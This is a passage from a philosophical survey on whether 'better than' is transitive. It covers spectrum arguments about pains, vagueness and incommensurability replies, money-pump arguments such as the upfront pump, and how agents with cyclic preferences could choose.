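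Cyclists have a better reply than the one about hair. If a bad life is one that is worse than a blank life, with no experiences at all, then the badness principle means that when one life is worse than another, and the other is worse than a blank life, the first is also worse than a blank life. This is transitivity with the blank life as one of the three items, and cyclists already reject transitivity. Nebel considers fixed standards like this one and says that the principle still seems true. But transitivity also seems true to most people, so this will do little to persuade a cyclist.

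Nebel's argument therefore has independent force only if being bad is more than comparing badly with something else. It probably is. A life containing nothing but undeserved suffering seems undesirable in itself, however terrible the alternatives are. A cyclist who denies this to keep the circle makes a large concession. Nebel isn't certain which of the two premises to reject.

### Making every part worse

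Huemer has an argument that doesn't assume transitivity either. He imagines a similar series of 100 pains, from a year of torture to 2⁹⁹ years of barely noticeable discomfort, and a person who must suffer either all the odd-numbered pains or all the even-numbered ones.

The even-numbered pains seem worse as a collection, because if we pair pain 1 with pain 2, pain 3 with pain 4, and so on up to 99 and 100, the even-numbered pain is worse in every pair. But we can also pair pain 2 with pain 3, pain 4 with pain 5, and so on up to 98 and 99, and then pair pain 100 with pain 1. Now the odd-numbered pain is worse in every pair, including the last, since a cyclist thinks that torture is worse than any amount of slight discomfort. Each collection would then have to be worse than the other. Even Temkin thinks this is impossible, since he accepts in *Reply to Horta* (2014) that if A is better than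 B in a given context, then B cannot be better than A in the same context.

The argument relies on a *dominance principle*: if we can pair off the parts of two collections so that every part of one is worse than its counterpart in the other, then the first collection is worse as a whole. One of Temkin's examples counts against this principle. Suppose we can either let one person suffer 1,000 days of pain or give 1,010 people one day of pain each. Spreading the pain out seems better, even though it adds ten days of pain. But if we do this for each of 1,000 different victims, the combined result is worse, because all 1,010 people suffer 1,000 days of pain, whereas concentrating the pain would have spared ten of them.

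A defender of dominance can answer that the days of pain affect one another. One day of pain in an otherwise normal life is easy to bear, but another day is very different for a person who already has 999. The principle is plausible only when the parts don't interact, and Huemer's fifty pains may interact too if the same person suffers them all.

Giving each pain to a different person would avoid this problem, but the argument would then no longer refute the cyclist. The two ways of pairing the pains would involve two outcomes, with the same even-numbered pains falling on different people. One outcome is worse for everyone than the odd-numbered pains, and the other is better for everyone. To get a contradiction, we must assume that the two outcomes are equally good and therefore compare in the same way with the odd-numbered pains, which a cyclist need not accept.

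So Huemer's argument is less decisive than it first appears, but people who accept the circle can escape it only by saying something hard to accept. They have to say that replacing every part of something with a better part might not improve the whole, even when the whole is just a list of pains.

### Steps that are not worse, or only almost worse

If there is no circle, at least one of the judgements is false. Handfield, in *Rational choice and the transitivity of betterness*, thinks the trade-off premise is the weakest. The severity premise compares two very different things, and most people are sure of the answer. The trade-off premise makes a claim about every step in the series, so it could be wrong in many more places.

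Handfield's own series has twelve steps, which run from a month of excruciating torture through food poisoning, bad flu and a migraine to many years of a mosquito bite. He imagines a man who agrees that most of these are worse than the one before. But when the man compares years of flu with even more years of a migraine, he has a preferential gap, meaning that he won't swap either for the other, even for a small bonus. Handfield suggests that the two pains may be *incommensurable*, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equally good.

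One gap in the series is not enough to remove the contradiction. Suppose flu and migraine are the only unranked pair. The migraine is better than everything after it, including the mosquito bite. The bite is better than the torture, and the torture is better than everything after it up to the flu. By transitivity, the migraine is better than the flu, which contradicts the assumption that the pair is unranked. With two gaps, the pains between them form a separate group that we cannot rank against the rest, and there is no contradiction.

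This explains how the series could avoid a circle, but not why people think there is one. People hesitate or disagree when they compare Bach's genius with Einstein's, but nearly all of them call the longer of two neighbouring pains worse. If some of these pains are unranked, we still need to explain why nearly everyone makes the same mistake.

In *Degrees of commensurability and the repugnant conclusion*, Hájek and Rabinowicz (2021) argue that incommensurability comes in degrees. On their account, one thing is better than another if every reasonable way of weighing the relevant considerations ranks it higher. If almost every reasonable way does, it is only *almost better*, and people easily confuse the two.

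Their example has four groups of people who spend their lives listening to music. The groups get much larger as the music gets worse, from Bach to Strauss to Kenny G to the local army band. Everyone agrees that at some point music turns into muzak, and that no number of people listening to muzak can make up for the loss of real music. But reasonable people disagree about where that point is.

| What counts as music | Ranking, from best to worst |
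|---|---|
| Bach, Strauss and Kenny G | Kenny G, Strauss, Bach, army band |
| Bach and Strauss | Strauss, Bach, army band, Kenny G |
| Bach only | Bach, army band, Kenny G, Strauss |

Two of the three rankings put Strauss above Bach, two put Kenny G above Strauss, and two put the army band above Kenny G. But all three put Bach above the army band. So each can be almost better than the one before, while the last is worse than the first. This is Condorcet's paradox with a fourth candidate and with different reasonable standards in place of voters.

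Longer series make the illusion stronger. With 26 options, as in the series of lives from A to Z, there can be 25 reasonable rankings, each with its line at a different step. At any given step, 24 of the 25 rankings, or 96%, rank the later life as worse than the one before it, yet all 25 rank A as worse than Z. It would not be surprising if people treated 96% as certainty.

The drawback is that each of these rankings contains a sharp threshold, where a slight drop in intensity matters more than any increase in duration. Hájek and Rabinowicz show that this is unavoidable if the rankings are complete and transitive. A threshold is plausible when crossing it destroys something important, such as a person's ability to lead a flourishing life. But a defender of the circle can make the steps as small as they like, and then no single step seems important enough to be the threshold. Handfield admits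 this, and replies that Temkin can't say where transitivity fails either.

It also isn't enough for a pain to be unranked against a milder neighbour that lasts twice as long. If an even longer period of the milder pain were definitely worse, we could put that in the series instead and close the gap. As Handfield and Rabinowicz (2018) explain in *Incommensurability and vagueness in spectrum arguments*, the two pains must remain unranked however long the milder one lasts. We might be unsure whether ten years of migraine is worse than five years of flu, but it is harder to believe that we would still be unsure if the migraine lasted a million years.

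Nebel's combined series creates a further difficulty. If one life is bad and another that we can compare with it is not, it seems that the bad one must be worse. Life A is bad, so if B were not bad, A would have to be worse than B. But on this view B is either worse than A or unranked against it, so B must be bad. If we repeat this argument along the series, we again conclude that Z is bad. In *A radical rejection of spectrum arguments*, Andersson (2026) also finds appeals to these unusual value relations unsatisfying. He argues for a more radical rejection of the trade-off premise, even though this departs further from the intuition behind the premise.

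A supporter of gaps might reply that some lives in the middle of Nebel's series are neither clearly bad nor clearly not bad. But that reply relies on vagueness, which may explain the whole puzzle without any gaps.

### Is the series a sorites paradox?

A *sorites paradox* uses many small steps to reach an absurd conclusion about a vague word. For example, suppose 1,000 people stand in a line, starting with someone 2.5 metres tall, and each is a millimetre shorter than the one before. A millimetre can't make the difference between tall and not tall, so it seems to follow that the last person, who is about 1.5 metres tall, is tall too. Nobody accepts this conclusion, and the mistake comes from the vagueness of "tall", although philosophers disagree about how to explain the mistake.

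Rachels and Derek Parfit argue that spectrum arguments differ from sorites paradoxes, because each step in a spectrum argument makes things better or worse, whereas each step in a sorites paradox seems to make no difference. Thomas (2021) shows in *Are Spectrum Arguments Defused by Vagueness?* that this difference doesn't matter. He says that one pleasure *outdoes* another if it is ecstatic for at least as long and contains more pleasure in total. If we start with a short period of ecstasy and repeatedly double its length while making it slightly less intense, each new pleasure seems to outdo the one before, because it contains more pleasure and a slight drop in intensity surely can't turn ecstasy into something else. But the last pleasure is barely noticeable, so it can't outdo the first.

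This argument has the same form as those of Rachels and Temkin, and each step makes a difference. Yet nobody would conclude that "outdoes" is intransitive. The argument fails because "ecstatic" is vague.

According to *supervaluationism*, a popular theory of vagueness, we can make a vague word precise in many acceptable ways, and a statement is true if it is true on all of them. For each step in the series, "this pleasure outdoes the one before" is true on nearly all acceptable meanings of "ecstatic", so it is nearly true. We can rely on a few nearly true statements, but a long chain of them can lead to a false conclusion. Thomas suggests that the same may be happening with "better than".

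Temkin's subtler objection is that the line of people and the series of pleasures differ. The people get shorter and shorter, so it makes sense that they eventually stop being tall. But each pleasure seems better than the last, and yet the pleasures end up worse than the first. Thomas replies that this assumes each pleasure really is better than the one before, which a supporter of the vagueness explanation doubts. As the series goes on, the pleasures may be better than the first on fewer and fewer acceptable meanings of "better", even if none is clearly worse than the one before it.

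Handfield has a different worry about earlier versions of this idea, which is that vagueness about which pains are awful doesn't guarantee vagueness about which are worse. Two similar pains may both be borderline cases of "awful" even though one is definitely worse than the other.

Like the appeal to gaps, this reply gives up the trade-off premise, but it is less drastic because no particular step has to be false. Its main drawback is the odd claim that there is a cut-off somewhere but no particular place where it is, though we may have to accept something like that about "tall" and "rich" anyway. Thomas shows that no general difference between the two kinds of argument rules out vagueness as an explanation of spectrum arguments, though he doesn't claim that it explains all of them. Nebel also tentatively leans towards this explanation.

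### Can we trust intuitions about millions of years?

Huemer would give up the severity premise instead. He thinks people judge how bad something is by how strongly they feel about it, and that these feelings don't grow in proportion when the numbers get large. Even if a billion years of pain is 1,000 times as bad as a million years, nobody feels 1,000 times as much aversion to it. So when people compare torture with an enormous amount of mild discomfort, they will underestimate the discomfort.

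This explanation is plausible, and it removes the need for gaps, vagueness or thresholds. But anyone who accepts Huemer's conclusion must also accept that a long enough hangnail is worse than two years of torture. Distrusting our intuitions about large numbers isn't enough to establish that, because the trade-off premise relies on them too. Nobody has a reliable feeling for whether 33 million years of mild pain is worse than 17 million years of very slightly stronger pain. And in Handfield's series, which ends after an ordinary number of years, the mosquito bite still seems much better than the torture.

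Voorhoeve doubts our intuitions about both premises. He cites studies in which people compare options that differ in two ways. When the options are similar in one respect, people tend to pay too little attention to it and focus on the other. Neighbouring pains have similar intensities but very different durations, so people may give duration too much weight. When they compare torture with a mosquito bite, they focus on the huge difference in intensity and give duration too little weight. These mistakes could produce a circle of judgements even if "better" is transitive.

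Temkin asks in reply whether Voorhoeve would choose four years of pain at −596 over two years of pain at −597. It is hard to imagine that he would, and hard to believe that only a bias would stop him. But Voorhoeve points out that a series with such small steps would last longer than the age of the universe before it reached a mild pain. If the series has to fit into roughly a human lifetime, the drops in intensity must be much bigger, and then it is less obvious that each pain is worse than the one before. Temkin suggests that seven doublings might be enough to get from a year of torture to 128 years of a mosquito bite, just as seven steps of two inches lead from a very short man to a very tall one. Voorhoeve replies that Temkin gives no reason to think that pain works like height.

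This is a problem for the spectrum argument. The trade-off premise is convincing when there are many small steps, but then we can't imagine the durations, and using a few large steps to make them imaginable makes the premise less convincing. Voorhoeve also questions whether people's views are as uniform as Temkin believes. In the only relevant study he knew of, which was about helping different numbers of people, only a minority of respondents held both views that produce the circle. That fits poorly with Temkin's estimate, from his lectures, that over 90% of people hold both, although the questions were different.

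Distrusting intuitions about vast quantities may not resolve every case. Kagan, who is mostly inclined to keep transitivity, finds one of Temkin's examples, which involves infinity, "particularly troubling". And if we ignored every intuition that involves large numbers, we would lose much of our evidence about population ethics, including the intuition that makes the Repugnant Conclusion seem repugnant.

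### A threshold that cyclists cannot avoid

The replies that keep the severity premise all seem to share a weakness. Somewhere in the series, a slight drop in intensity must matter so much that no extra duration can make the milder pain worse. Pummer (2017), in *Spectrum arguments and hypersensitivity*, calls this *hypersensitivity* and finds it implausible. But he argues that it isn't a good reason to give up transitivity, because people who give it up have the same problem.

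For each intensity of pain, we can ask whether some duration of it would be worse than two years of torture. At the intensity of torture, the answer is yes, since three years of torture is worse than two. At the intensity of a hangnail, the severity premise makes the answer no. So somewhere between them there must be two slightly different intensities where the stronger pain would be worse than two years of torture if it lasted long enough, but the milder one would not be even if it lasted a billion years. This argument doesn't use transitivity, so rejecting transitivity doesn't avoid this conclusion.

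Temkin can answer that duration makes up for a slight difference in intensity when we compare neighbouring pains, but that different considerations matter when we compare each of them with torture. In *Reply to Horta*, he explains that his two Standard Views never contradict each other, because neither applies to the cases the other covers. Pummer thinks this is possible but very implausible. If enough extra time makes up for a slight drop in intensity when we compare two pains directly, it should also do so when we compare each of them with a third.

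Anyone who accepts the severity premise must therefore believe in a threshold, though perhaps a vague one, whether or not they accept transitivity. Giving up transitivity saves only the judgements that each pain is worse than its neighbour. These judgements are very convincing one at a time, but saving them is a small gain if the cyclist must also reject dominance and say that a life worse than a bad one might not be bad. The only way to avoid a threshold is to accept, as Huemer does, that enough hangnails are worse than torture.

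Giving up transitivity doesn't tell us which life in the series to choose, either. *Betterness, Spectrum Cases and the Challenge to Transitivity in Axiology* argues that the possible answers are the same whether or not "better" is transitive, which weakens the challenge to transitivity. The philosopher Oscar Horta similarly objected that rejecting transitivity doesn't solve the problem these examples pose. Temkin answered that he is looking for the truth, which may be unhelpful. He is right that an unhelpful view can be true. But his case against transitivity rests on how implausible the alternatives are, and in that respect the circle has fewer advantages than it first seemed to have.

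## Does the money pump show that cyclic preferences are irrational?

The arguments so far were about which value judgements are true. The best-known argument against cyclic preferences is instead about what happens to a person who acts on them. A *money pump* is a series of offers in which someone's own preferences lead her to pay for something she could have kept for free. If a rational person would never do that, and cyclic preferences make someone do it, it seems that those preferences must be irrational.

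### The standard pump

The first example of a money pump appeared in a 1955 article by Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes. As Levy (2014) retells it in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, a Mr S. prefers being a full professor on $5,000 to being an associate professor on $5,500, and prefers that to being an assistant professor on $6,000. But he also prefers the assistant professorship to the full professorship. His head of department takes $25 to promote him from assistant to associate professor, and another $25 to make him a full professor. The head then remembers that Mr S. would prefer to be an assistant professor, and can arrange that too.

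The same thing can happen with Thoma's apartments. She prefers Lake to Garden, Brick to Lake and Garden to Brick. Suppose she has signed for Garden, and a landlord who owns all three offers her Lake instead. She accepts, and then accepts his offer of Brick for Lake. The landlord then offers her Garden in exchange for Brick and $10. She prefers Garden to Brick by more than that, so she pays. She now has the apartment she started with and $10 less, and the landlord can repeat the trades.

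This works only if Thoma doesn't know which offers are coming. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, a book-length defence of the argument, Gustafsson (2022) insists that Thoma must know every offer in advance, because losing money to someone who knows more than you do isn't a sign of irrationality. But then she can use *backward induction*, which means working out what she would do at the last step and reasoning back from there.

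If she held Brick, she would pay $10 to return to Garden. So if she traded Lake for Brick, she would end up back in Garden, $10 poorer. She prefers Lake to that, so she would stay in Lake. The landlord's opening offer is therefore a choice between Lake and Garden, and she takes Lake. She makes one trade, pays nothing, and gets an apartment she prefers to the one she had.

### A landlord who keeps asking

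*Money Pump with Foresight* (Rabinowicz, 2000) describes a pump that works on people who reason this way. The landlord now makes exactly three offers, and each depends on what Thoma holds at the time: Lake for Garden, Brick for Lake, or Garden for Brick and $10. If she refuses an offer, the landlord repeats it in the next round. In the last round she always accepts, because she prefers what she is offered to what she holds.

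| First offer | Second offer | She then holds | She ends up with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | Accept | Brick | Garden, $10 poorer |
| Accept | Refuse | Lake | Brick |
| Refuse | Accept | Lake | Brick |
| Refuse | Refuse | Garden | Lake |

If she has accepted the first offer, the second is a choice between Garden at a cost of $10 and Brick, so she accepts. If she has refused the first offer, the second is a choice between Brick and Lake, so she also accepts. The first offer is therefore a choice between Garden at a cost of $10 and Brick, and she accepts it. She makes all three trades and pays $10 for an apartment she could have kept by refusing every time.

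By backward induction, she should accept the first offer partly because of what she would do if she had refused it. But by the same reasoning, refusing would be irrational, so why should she trust herself to act rationally afterward? Dougherty (2014), in *A Deluxe Money Pump*, points out that she can reach the bottom row of the table only by making two mistakes in a row, and someone who had done that might well expect to make another. Rabinowicz had replied that in such a short series, a person confident in her own reasoning could dismiss her lapses as isolated. But as Dougherty says, that reply covers only people who start out confident enough.

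The doubt can even be self-justifying. Suppose Thoma expects that if she accepted the first offer, she would foolishly refuse the other two and be left with Lake, but if she refused it, she would end up with Brick. She prefers Brick, so she refuses. Accepting would therefore be irrational, so the foolish refusals she predicts would come only after an irrational choice, which is when she has reason to expect them.

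Dougherty avoids the problem by doing without backward induction. In his example, Jones has cyclic tastes in ice cream and owns a pint each of vanilla, strawberry and chocolate. She may swap vanilla and a small fee for strawberry, strawberry for chocolate, and chocolate for vanilla. She prefers making each swap to declining it, whatever she does about the other two. If she makes all three, she has the same three pints and less money. But the argument requires that the goods come in separate portions, that her tastes don't depend on how much she already has, and that accepting one swap doesn't affect whether she accepts the others. It therefore doesn't apply to Thoma, who needs only one apartment.

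### Paying at the first step

*A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz 2020) presents a better solution, the *upfront money pump*. Thoma again starts with Garden and knows everything in advance. The landlord makes at most three offers and leaves as soon as she accepts one. If she refuses them all, she keeps Garden for free.

| Offer | If she accepts | If she refuses, she expects |
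|---|---|---|
| 1. Pay $10 and keep Garden | Garden, $10 poorer | Brick |
| 2. Swap Garden for Brick | Brick | Lake |
| 3. Swap Garden for Lake | Lake | Garden |

The table is easiest to read from the bottom. She would accept the third offer because she prefers Lake to Garden. Knowing this, she would accept the second, since refusing it would get her Lake and she prefers Brick. Knowing that too, she accepts the first, since refusing it would get her Brick and she would rather have Garden, even at a cost of $10. So she pays $10 for nothing at the first offer, even though she foresees how she would respond to the later ones.

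In this pump, backward induction always recommends a choice that ends the dealing. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz can therefore defend backward induction here while assuming only that Thoma stays rational, and trusts herself to, as long as her earlier choices were rational. Suppose it were rational to refuse both of the first two offers. Then she would reach the third still trusting herself to be rational, and would expect to take Lake. But then turning down Brick was a mistake, which contradicts the supposition. So at least one of the two refusals is irrational.

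Suppose it were rational to refuse the first offer. Then the irrational refusal must be the second one, and since she is still rational at that point, she would take Brick. But she prefers Garden at a cost of $10 to Brick, so refusing the first offer wasn't rational. Her only rational choice is to pay. The same proof doesn't work for the persistent landlord, because there we would have to show where she ends up after *accepting* the first offer. If accepting might be irrational, we can't be sure how she would behave afterwards.

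Thoma could also lose much more than $10. Suppose she would pay one more cent for the apartment she prefers in each pair, however much she has already lost. The landlord could then prepare about 100 million offers, each costing one cent more than the one after it, and she would pay over a million dollars at the start to keep Garden.

The money pump works on longer circles too, including the 26 lives from a year of agony (A) to a very long-lasting hangnail (Z). Suppose someone facing life A accepts every judgement in that circle. She can keep A and accept one extra mosquito bite. If she refuses, she is offered a swap for B, then for C if she refuses B, and so on down to Z. She would accept Z if she got that far, because she prefers it to A. She would therefore accept Y just before it, because she prefers Y to Z, and the same reasoning applies at each earlier offer back to B. Her first choice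 is therefore between B and A with an extra bite. She prefers the latter, so she accepts the bite and is left with the year of agony as well, although she could have had Z, which she prefers to A.

### Preferences that are intransitive but not cyclic

The upfront pump no longer works as it stands if Thoma prefers Brick to Lake and Lake to Garden, but rates Garden and Brick as exactly equal. If she starts with Brick, the last offer would be Garden, which she could accept or refuse, so she can't predict what refusing the earlier offers would lead to.

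Gustafsson repairs the argument by adding a small cost to Brick. If Garden and Brick are exactly equal, then Garden should be better than Brick with a $1 fee. And if she prefers Brick to Lake by more than $1, she still prefers Brick with the fee to Lake. Her preferences now form a cycle: she prefers Brick with the fee to Lake, Lake to Garden, and Garden to Brick with the fee.

This assumes that any cost, however small, breaks a tie. Gustafsson admits that this is a special case of transitivity, so a critic may object that the argument assumes part of what it is meant to prove. Someone could also be indifferent between free trips to Austin and Boston, and stay indifferent if the Boston trip cost $1. Gustafsson answers that such a person has a preferential gap, or something that behaves just like one, and that this case needs a separate argument.

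He also has a method that doesn't assume that costs break ties. Take a coffee drinker like the earlier one, who rates one lump of sugar as exactly equal to two, and two as exactly equal to three, but prefers one to three. Offer her these tickets, which pay out according to the colour on a spinner:

| | Red | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket 1 | 1 lump | 3 lumps | 2 lumps |
| Ticket 2 | 3 lumps | 2 lumps | 1 lump |
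| Ticket 3 | 2 lumps | 1 lump | 3 lumps |

Ticket 1 gives her a better cup than ticket 2 on red and an equally good one on blue and green, so she should prefer ticket 1. In the same way, she should prefer ticket 2 to ticket 3 because of green, and ticket 3 to ticket 1 because of blue. Her strict preferences over tickets therefore form a circle even though her strict preferences over cups don't, and the landlord's method works on tickets as well as on apartments.

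In *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, Mongin (2012) finds this ingenious but limited. Each preference between tickets depends on a single colour, so if the drinker is convinced that red will never come up, she has no reason to prefer ticket 1 to ticket 2, and her preferences between the tickets no longer form a cycle. Telling her that the spinner is fair won't help the exploiter unless she believes it.

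Her preferences might also depend on the event that decides the prize. Mongin imagines a climber choosing among three Alpine peaks. If he is very fit next year, he will find them all equally dull, and if he is unfit, equally horrendous. He will prefer the highest to the lowest only if he is moderately fit, and even then he can't tell either of them from the one in between. If the prizes depend on his fitness, he has a strict preference in only one column of the table, which is not enough to form a cycle. A coloured spinner would still leave him uncertain about his fitness, so Mongin doubts that it solves the problem. He concludes that the argument is valid but doesn't cover every case.

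Neither method works if Thoma cannot rank Garden and Brick. A cost of $1 need not settle a choice between things she can't rank, and a ticket that swaps one for the other is neither better nor worse on that colour. The argument for transitivity needs completeness here. Gustafsson can do without completeness when a chain of preferences and exact ties, including at least one strict preference, leads back to where it started. But when the two ends of the chain are unranked, he first has to show that it is irrational to leave them unranked.

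He needs another pump for that. Suppose Thoma starts with Garden, can't rank it against Brick, and still can't if Garden costs $10. She could swap Garden for Brick, then pay $10 to swap back, without ever choosing something she likes less. But nothing requires her to make the second swap, and if she doesn't, the landlord has only exchanged one apartment for another.

Gustafsson therefore argues for a cautious rule that forbids giving something up if you might end up buying it back and can't end up with anything you prefer to it. This rule protects her from the two swaps, but in a longer series of offers it leads her to pay at the start, much as in the upfront pump. This argument depends on several assumptions about gaps and about how the rationality of one choice relates to that of later ones, so the case for completeness is more open to doubt than the case against cyclic preferences.

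### What the upfront pump assumes

The upfront pump works only if Thoma prefers Garden to Brick by enough to pay something for it. Gustafsson thinks that anyone who prefers one thing to another must do so by some margin, however small. If there were no such margin, she could escape the pump by refusing ever to pay, a reply for which he cites the philosopher Arif Ahmed. The payment can be any loss she cares about, and if the smallest coin is too much, the landlord can ask her to accept a tiny chance of losing it. The landlord also needs only one step of the circle where she would pay. She would be safe in every case only if she wouldn't give up anything to satisfy any of the preferences in the circle, which hardly describes someone who gives up 60 square metres for a better view and a shorter commute.

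Another assumption is that the offers she has already refused make no difference to what she should choose now. Thoma could keep Garden for free by refusing three times. She doesn't, because by the last offer she would rather have Lake, and Gustafsson treats anything she passed up earlier as a sunk cost. The post *money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* objects that this treats people as if they had no memory. That is too strong, since she can remember every offer and still think they have no bearing on which apartment to take. But people do stick to plans because they made them, and someone who resolved to refuse all three offers and did so would lose nothing. The money pump therefore depends on Gustafsson's argument that such resolve is not rational.

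Thoma might also say that paying $10 for Garden *when she could have kept it for free* is a different outcome from paying $10 for Garden. She could then prefer Brick to the first outcome, and so refuse to pay, while still preferring the second outcome to Brick. Like Voorhoeve, Gustafsson limits such redescriptions. He counts two outcomes as the same if and only if rationality requires us to be indifferent between them.

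John Broome's example of Maurice shows how the rule works. Maurice prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering, and staying at home to visiting Rome. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because turning down mountaineering to stay at home would be cowardly. Gustafsson allows Maurice to care about cowardice, so staying at home out of cowardice and staying at home for another reason count as different outcomes, and Maurice's preferences are no longer cyclic. Thoma can't use this defense if Gustafsson is right that it's irrational to care merely about what else she could have had.

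A follower of Temkin may not grant him that, since on the essentially comparative view the alternatives are sometimes worth caring about. The rule doesn't settle this dispute, because we can apply it only after deciding which differences a rational person may care about. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in an imaginary conversation with someone whose preferences are intransitive, raises the worry that if defenders of transitivity redescribe the outcomes whenever they meet an awkward example, they are choosing when their principle has content.

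Some redescriptions are harmless. In a discussion titled *a confusion about preference orderings*, a commenter describes someone who likes red shirts on weekdays and green ones at weekends, and pays $1 to change every Saturday and Monday. Nobody is exploiting him, because he gets the shirt he wants each day. But suppose he holds a ticket for a red shirt next Monday, and for that day he prefers yellow to red, green to yellow and red to green. He could trade his red ticket for a yellow one, trade that for a green one, and pay $1 to get the red ticket back. He would then have $1 less and wear the same shirt on Monday as if he had never traded. The pump works as long as he cares only about the shirt and the money, not the trading itself.

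Finally, the trades have to be possible. Apartments can easily be traded, but the population examples involve different people coming into existence. Some philosophers think that a person could have come into existence only through the chain of events that produced them. On a strict version of that view, no series of offers could lead to the same people by different routes, so there could be no pump in these examples. Gustafsson finds the view dubious.

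### Losing money and being at fault

Even if the upfront pump works, Thoma's losing money doesn't by itself show that her preferences are at fault.

The money pump argument is weak as practical advice. Few people will ever meet a landlord like Thoma's, and Carlsmith suspects that someone who wants more money or influence might do better to practise public speaking than to get rid of their cyclic preferences. To get rid of hers, Thoma would also have to give up one of three preferences that each reflect something she cares about, and the prospect of losing $10 is no reason to give up one rather than another.

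But Gustafsson argues that there is no such thing as rational luck, so whether Thoma is rational can't depend on whether she happens to meet an exploiter. If her preferences would force her to do something irrational in even one possible situation, they are irrational in all of them. He says explicitly that his argument does not aim to show that cyclic preferences have bad effects. He agrees that paying $10 at the first step is sensible given her preferences, which is why he blames the preferences.

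This also explains why Gustafsson dismisses some replies to the argument. Ahmed proposes a rule that would have Thoma refuse the first offer, and argues that people who follow it avoid exploitation even if backward induction shows that people like her are irrational. Gustafsson replies that this is irrelevant, since the question was whether they are irrational.

Brian Hedden objects that rational people can also end up worse off than they needed to be. In a prisoner's dilemma, two people each do what is best for themselves, and both do worse than if they had cooperated. Perhaps Thoma at the first offer and Thoma at the last are like two such people. Gustafsson answers that the prisoners fail because they want different things, whereas Thoma's preferences stay the same throughout, so she should be able to cooperate with herself. This is a good reply, although a defender of cyclic preferences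 could say that having the same preferences throughout doesn't help when those preferences are cyclic.

The inventors of these pumps have been more cautious. In 2000 Rabinowicz pointed out that a persistent bookmaker can also exploit people who break the Reflection principle, which says roughly that your beliefs now should match the beliefs you expect to have later. He used the comparison to question whether being exploitable proves someone is irrational. It is often reasonable to distrust a belief you expect to have later, for instance after several drinks. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz leave the question open in their joint article.

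Chrisoula Andreou accepts that a rational person would not knowingly let this happen, but she blames the choices, not the preferences. *Preferences: What We Can and Can't Do with Them* (Thoma 2024) explains that Andreou thinks it is irrational to make a series of choices that leads to one option when an otherwise identical option, better in one respect, was available. Ending up with Garden at a cost of $10 is irrational by this standard, because Garden was available for free. So rationality may require someone with cyclic preferences to choose against one of them, but she can then keep them all. Thoma agrees that this position is coherent. If rational people may sometimes choose an option they like less, the money pump shows only that Thoma, as the tenant in her apartment example, should not have paid.

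In 2013, Gustafsson gave an argument that avoids this reply by dropping the series of choices. Suppose Thoma has to make a single choice among the three apartments. Whichever she takes, she prefers another, so her preferences can't guide her to a satisfactory choice, which is what preferences are for. This argument doesn't depend on money, foresight or sticking to a plan, and Gustafsson suggests that it may be what Davidson and his colleagues had in mind.

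Levy replies that a preference between two options need not carry over to a choice among three. Thoma might prefer Lake to Garden when only those two are available, but not when Brick is available as well, in which case she can take Garden and be satisfied. Similarly, Maurice can happily choose Rome when all three holidays are possible, since going to Rome isn't cowardly. Gustafsson measures Thoma's satisfaction by her preferences between pairs, which Levy says don't apply when all three options are available. Anyone who defends cyclic preferences already knows that each option in the circle loses to another, so calling that irrational asserts the conclusion without arguing for it.

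Levy's reply is weaker against the upfront pump. The last offer in that pump is an ordinary choice between two apartments, and once Thoma foresees what she will do later, each earlier offer is in effect also a choice between two. To refuse to pay, she would have to let an option she knows she won't end up with change which of the other two she prefers.

A different argument needs neither an exploiter nor a series of choices. Carlsmith imagines someone who prefers apples to oranges, oranges to pears, pears to grapes and grapes to apples. She is offered two lotteries, each decided by a fair coin. The first gives her apples or pears, and the second gives her oranges or grapes. If we pair apples with oranges and pears with grapes, the first lottery gives her the fruit she prefers however the coin lands. If we instead pair apples with grapes and pears with oranges, the second lottery does, so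 she would have to prefer each lottery to the other.

This argument adds a coin toss to Huemer's argument about odd- and even-numbered pains, which makes it stronger. Huemer's critics could say that pains in the same life affect one another, but an apple and a pear assigned to opposite outcomes of a coin toss can't, because the agent will get only one of them. To avoid the conclusion, she must either deny that a lottery is better when it gives her something better however the coin lands, or care which fruit goes with heads and which with tails.

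A money pump is about preferences, so it bears on what is really better only if a rational person can always prefer the better of two things. Temkin could deny that and say that someone who saw the value of everything correctly could be exploited through no fault of her own. He can't answer the argument from lotteries this way, because it is just as good if we replace "she prefers" with "is better than".

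## Could an agent accept that "better" is cyclic and still choose sensibly?

A money pump exploits someone's choices, so a person who thinks "better" is cyclic can try to keep the belief and choose differently, as Rachels does. Handfield's *Rational choice and the transitivity of betterness* quotes Rachels's objection that the pump assumes a rational agent always prefers what is better and acts on that preference "no matter what". Rachels gives up this assumption along with transitivity. A rational agent can see that paying for a round trip wastes money, so she won't pay.

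We now know one thing she won't do, but we still need to know what she chooses when each of her options is worse than another of them.

### Temkin's reply and the choice of torture

Temkin thinks the money pump relies on a bad rule of choice, which Handfield calls *local maximisation*: always taking an option that is better than all the others currently available. People who always followed this rule would never quit smoking, start exercising or study hard, because each of these means accepting something worse now for something better later. Temkin adds that the pump shows only that it is sometimes irrational to both keep nontransitive preferences and repeatedly act on them, and that people who want their lives to go well won't keep trading until they are bankrupt.

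He is right about the rule, but the upfront pump works even on people who foresee every offer, and such people can quit smoking.

A more sensible rule is *global maximisation*, which means considering every outcome you could reach through a series of choices and aiming for one that no other reachable outcome beats. Handfield applies this to his series of twelve pains, which runs from torture to a mosquito bite. Suppose someone can choose any of these pains without giving anything up, and believes that "better" is cyclic among them. Each pain is then worse than some other, so no choice satisfies the rule. Handfield imagines that she decides all the choices are equally rational, picks at random and gets the torture.

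Temkin's reply doesn't help here, because nobody has exploited her and she has chosen only once. The result is also awkward for anyone who accepts the circle, since one of the main reasons for accepting it was that torture is obviously much worse than a mosquito bite. Temkin offers no rule that avoids this result, and he admits that, beyond the challenges it raises, his book gives "little guidance" about where to go next.

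Handfield may be too quick to conclude that the rule permits every option because it recommends none. *Irrationality and Indecision* (Sandmann 2023) describes a student, Sophie, who prefers physics to philosophy, philosophy to political science, and political science to physics. She has to choose a subject only once, so no one can money-pump her. But if she can justify choosing a subject only when she prefers no other subject to it, she can't justify choosing any of the three. Sandmann calls this indecision. On this reading, the rule permits none of the options, including the torture.

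This doesn't much help someone who has to choose. Sophie might discover that she prefers mathematics to all three, or that a philosophy degree includes the courses on quantum theory she wanted from physics. If neither happens, she can still justify her choice by a weaker standard, and social choice theorists have worked out several.

### Four options and five rules

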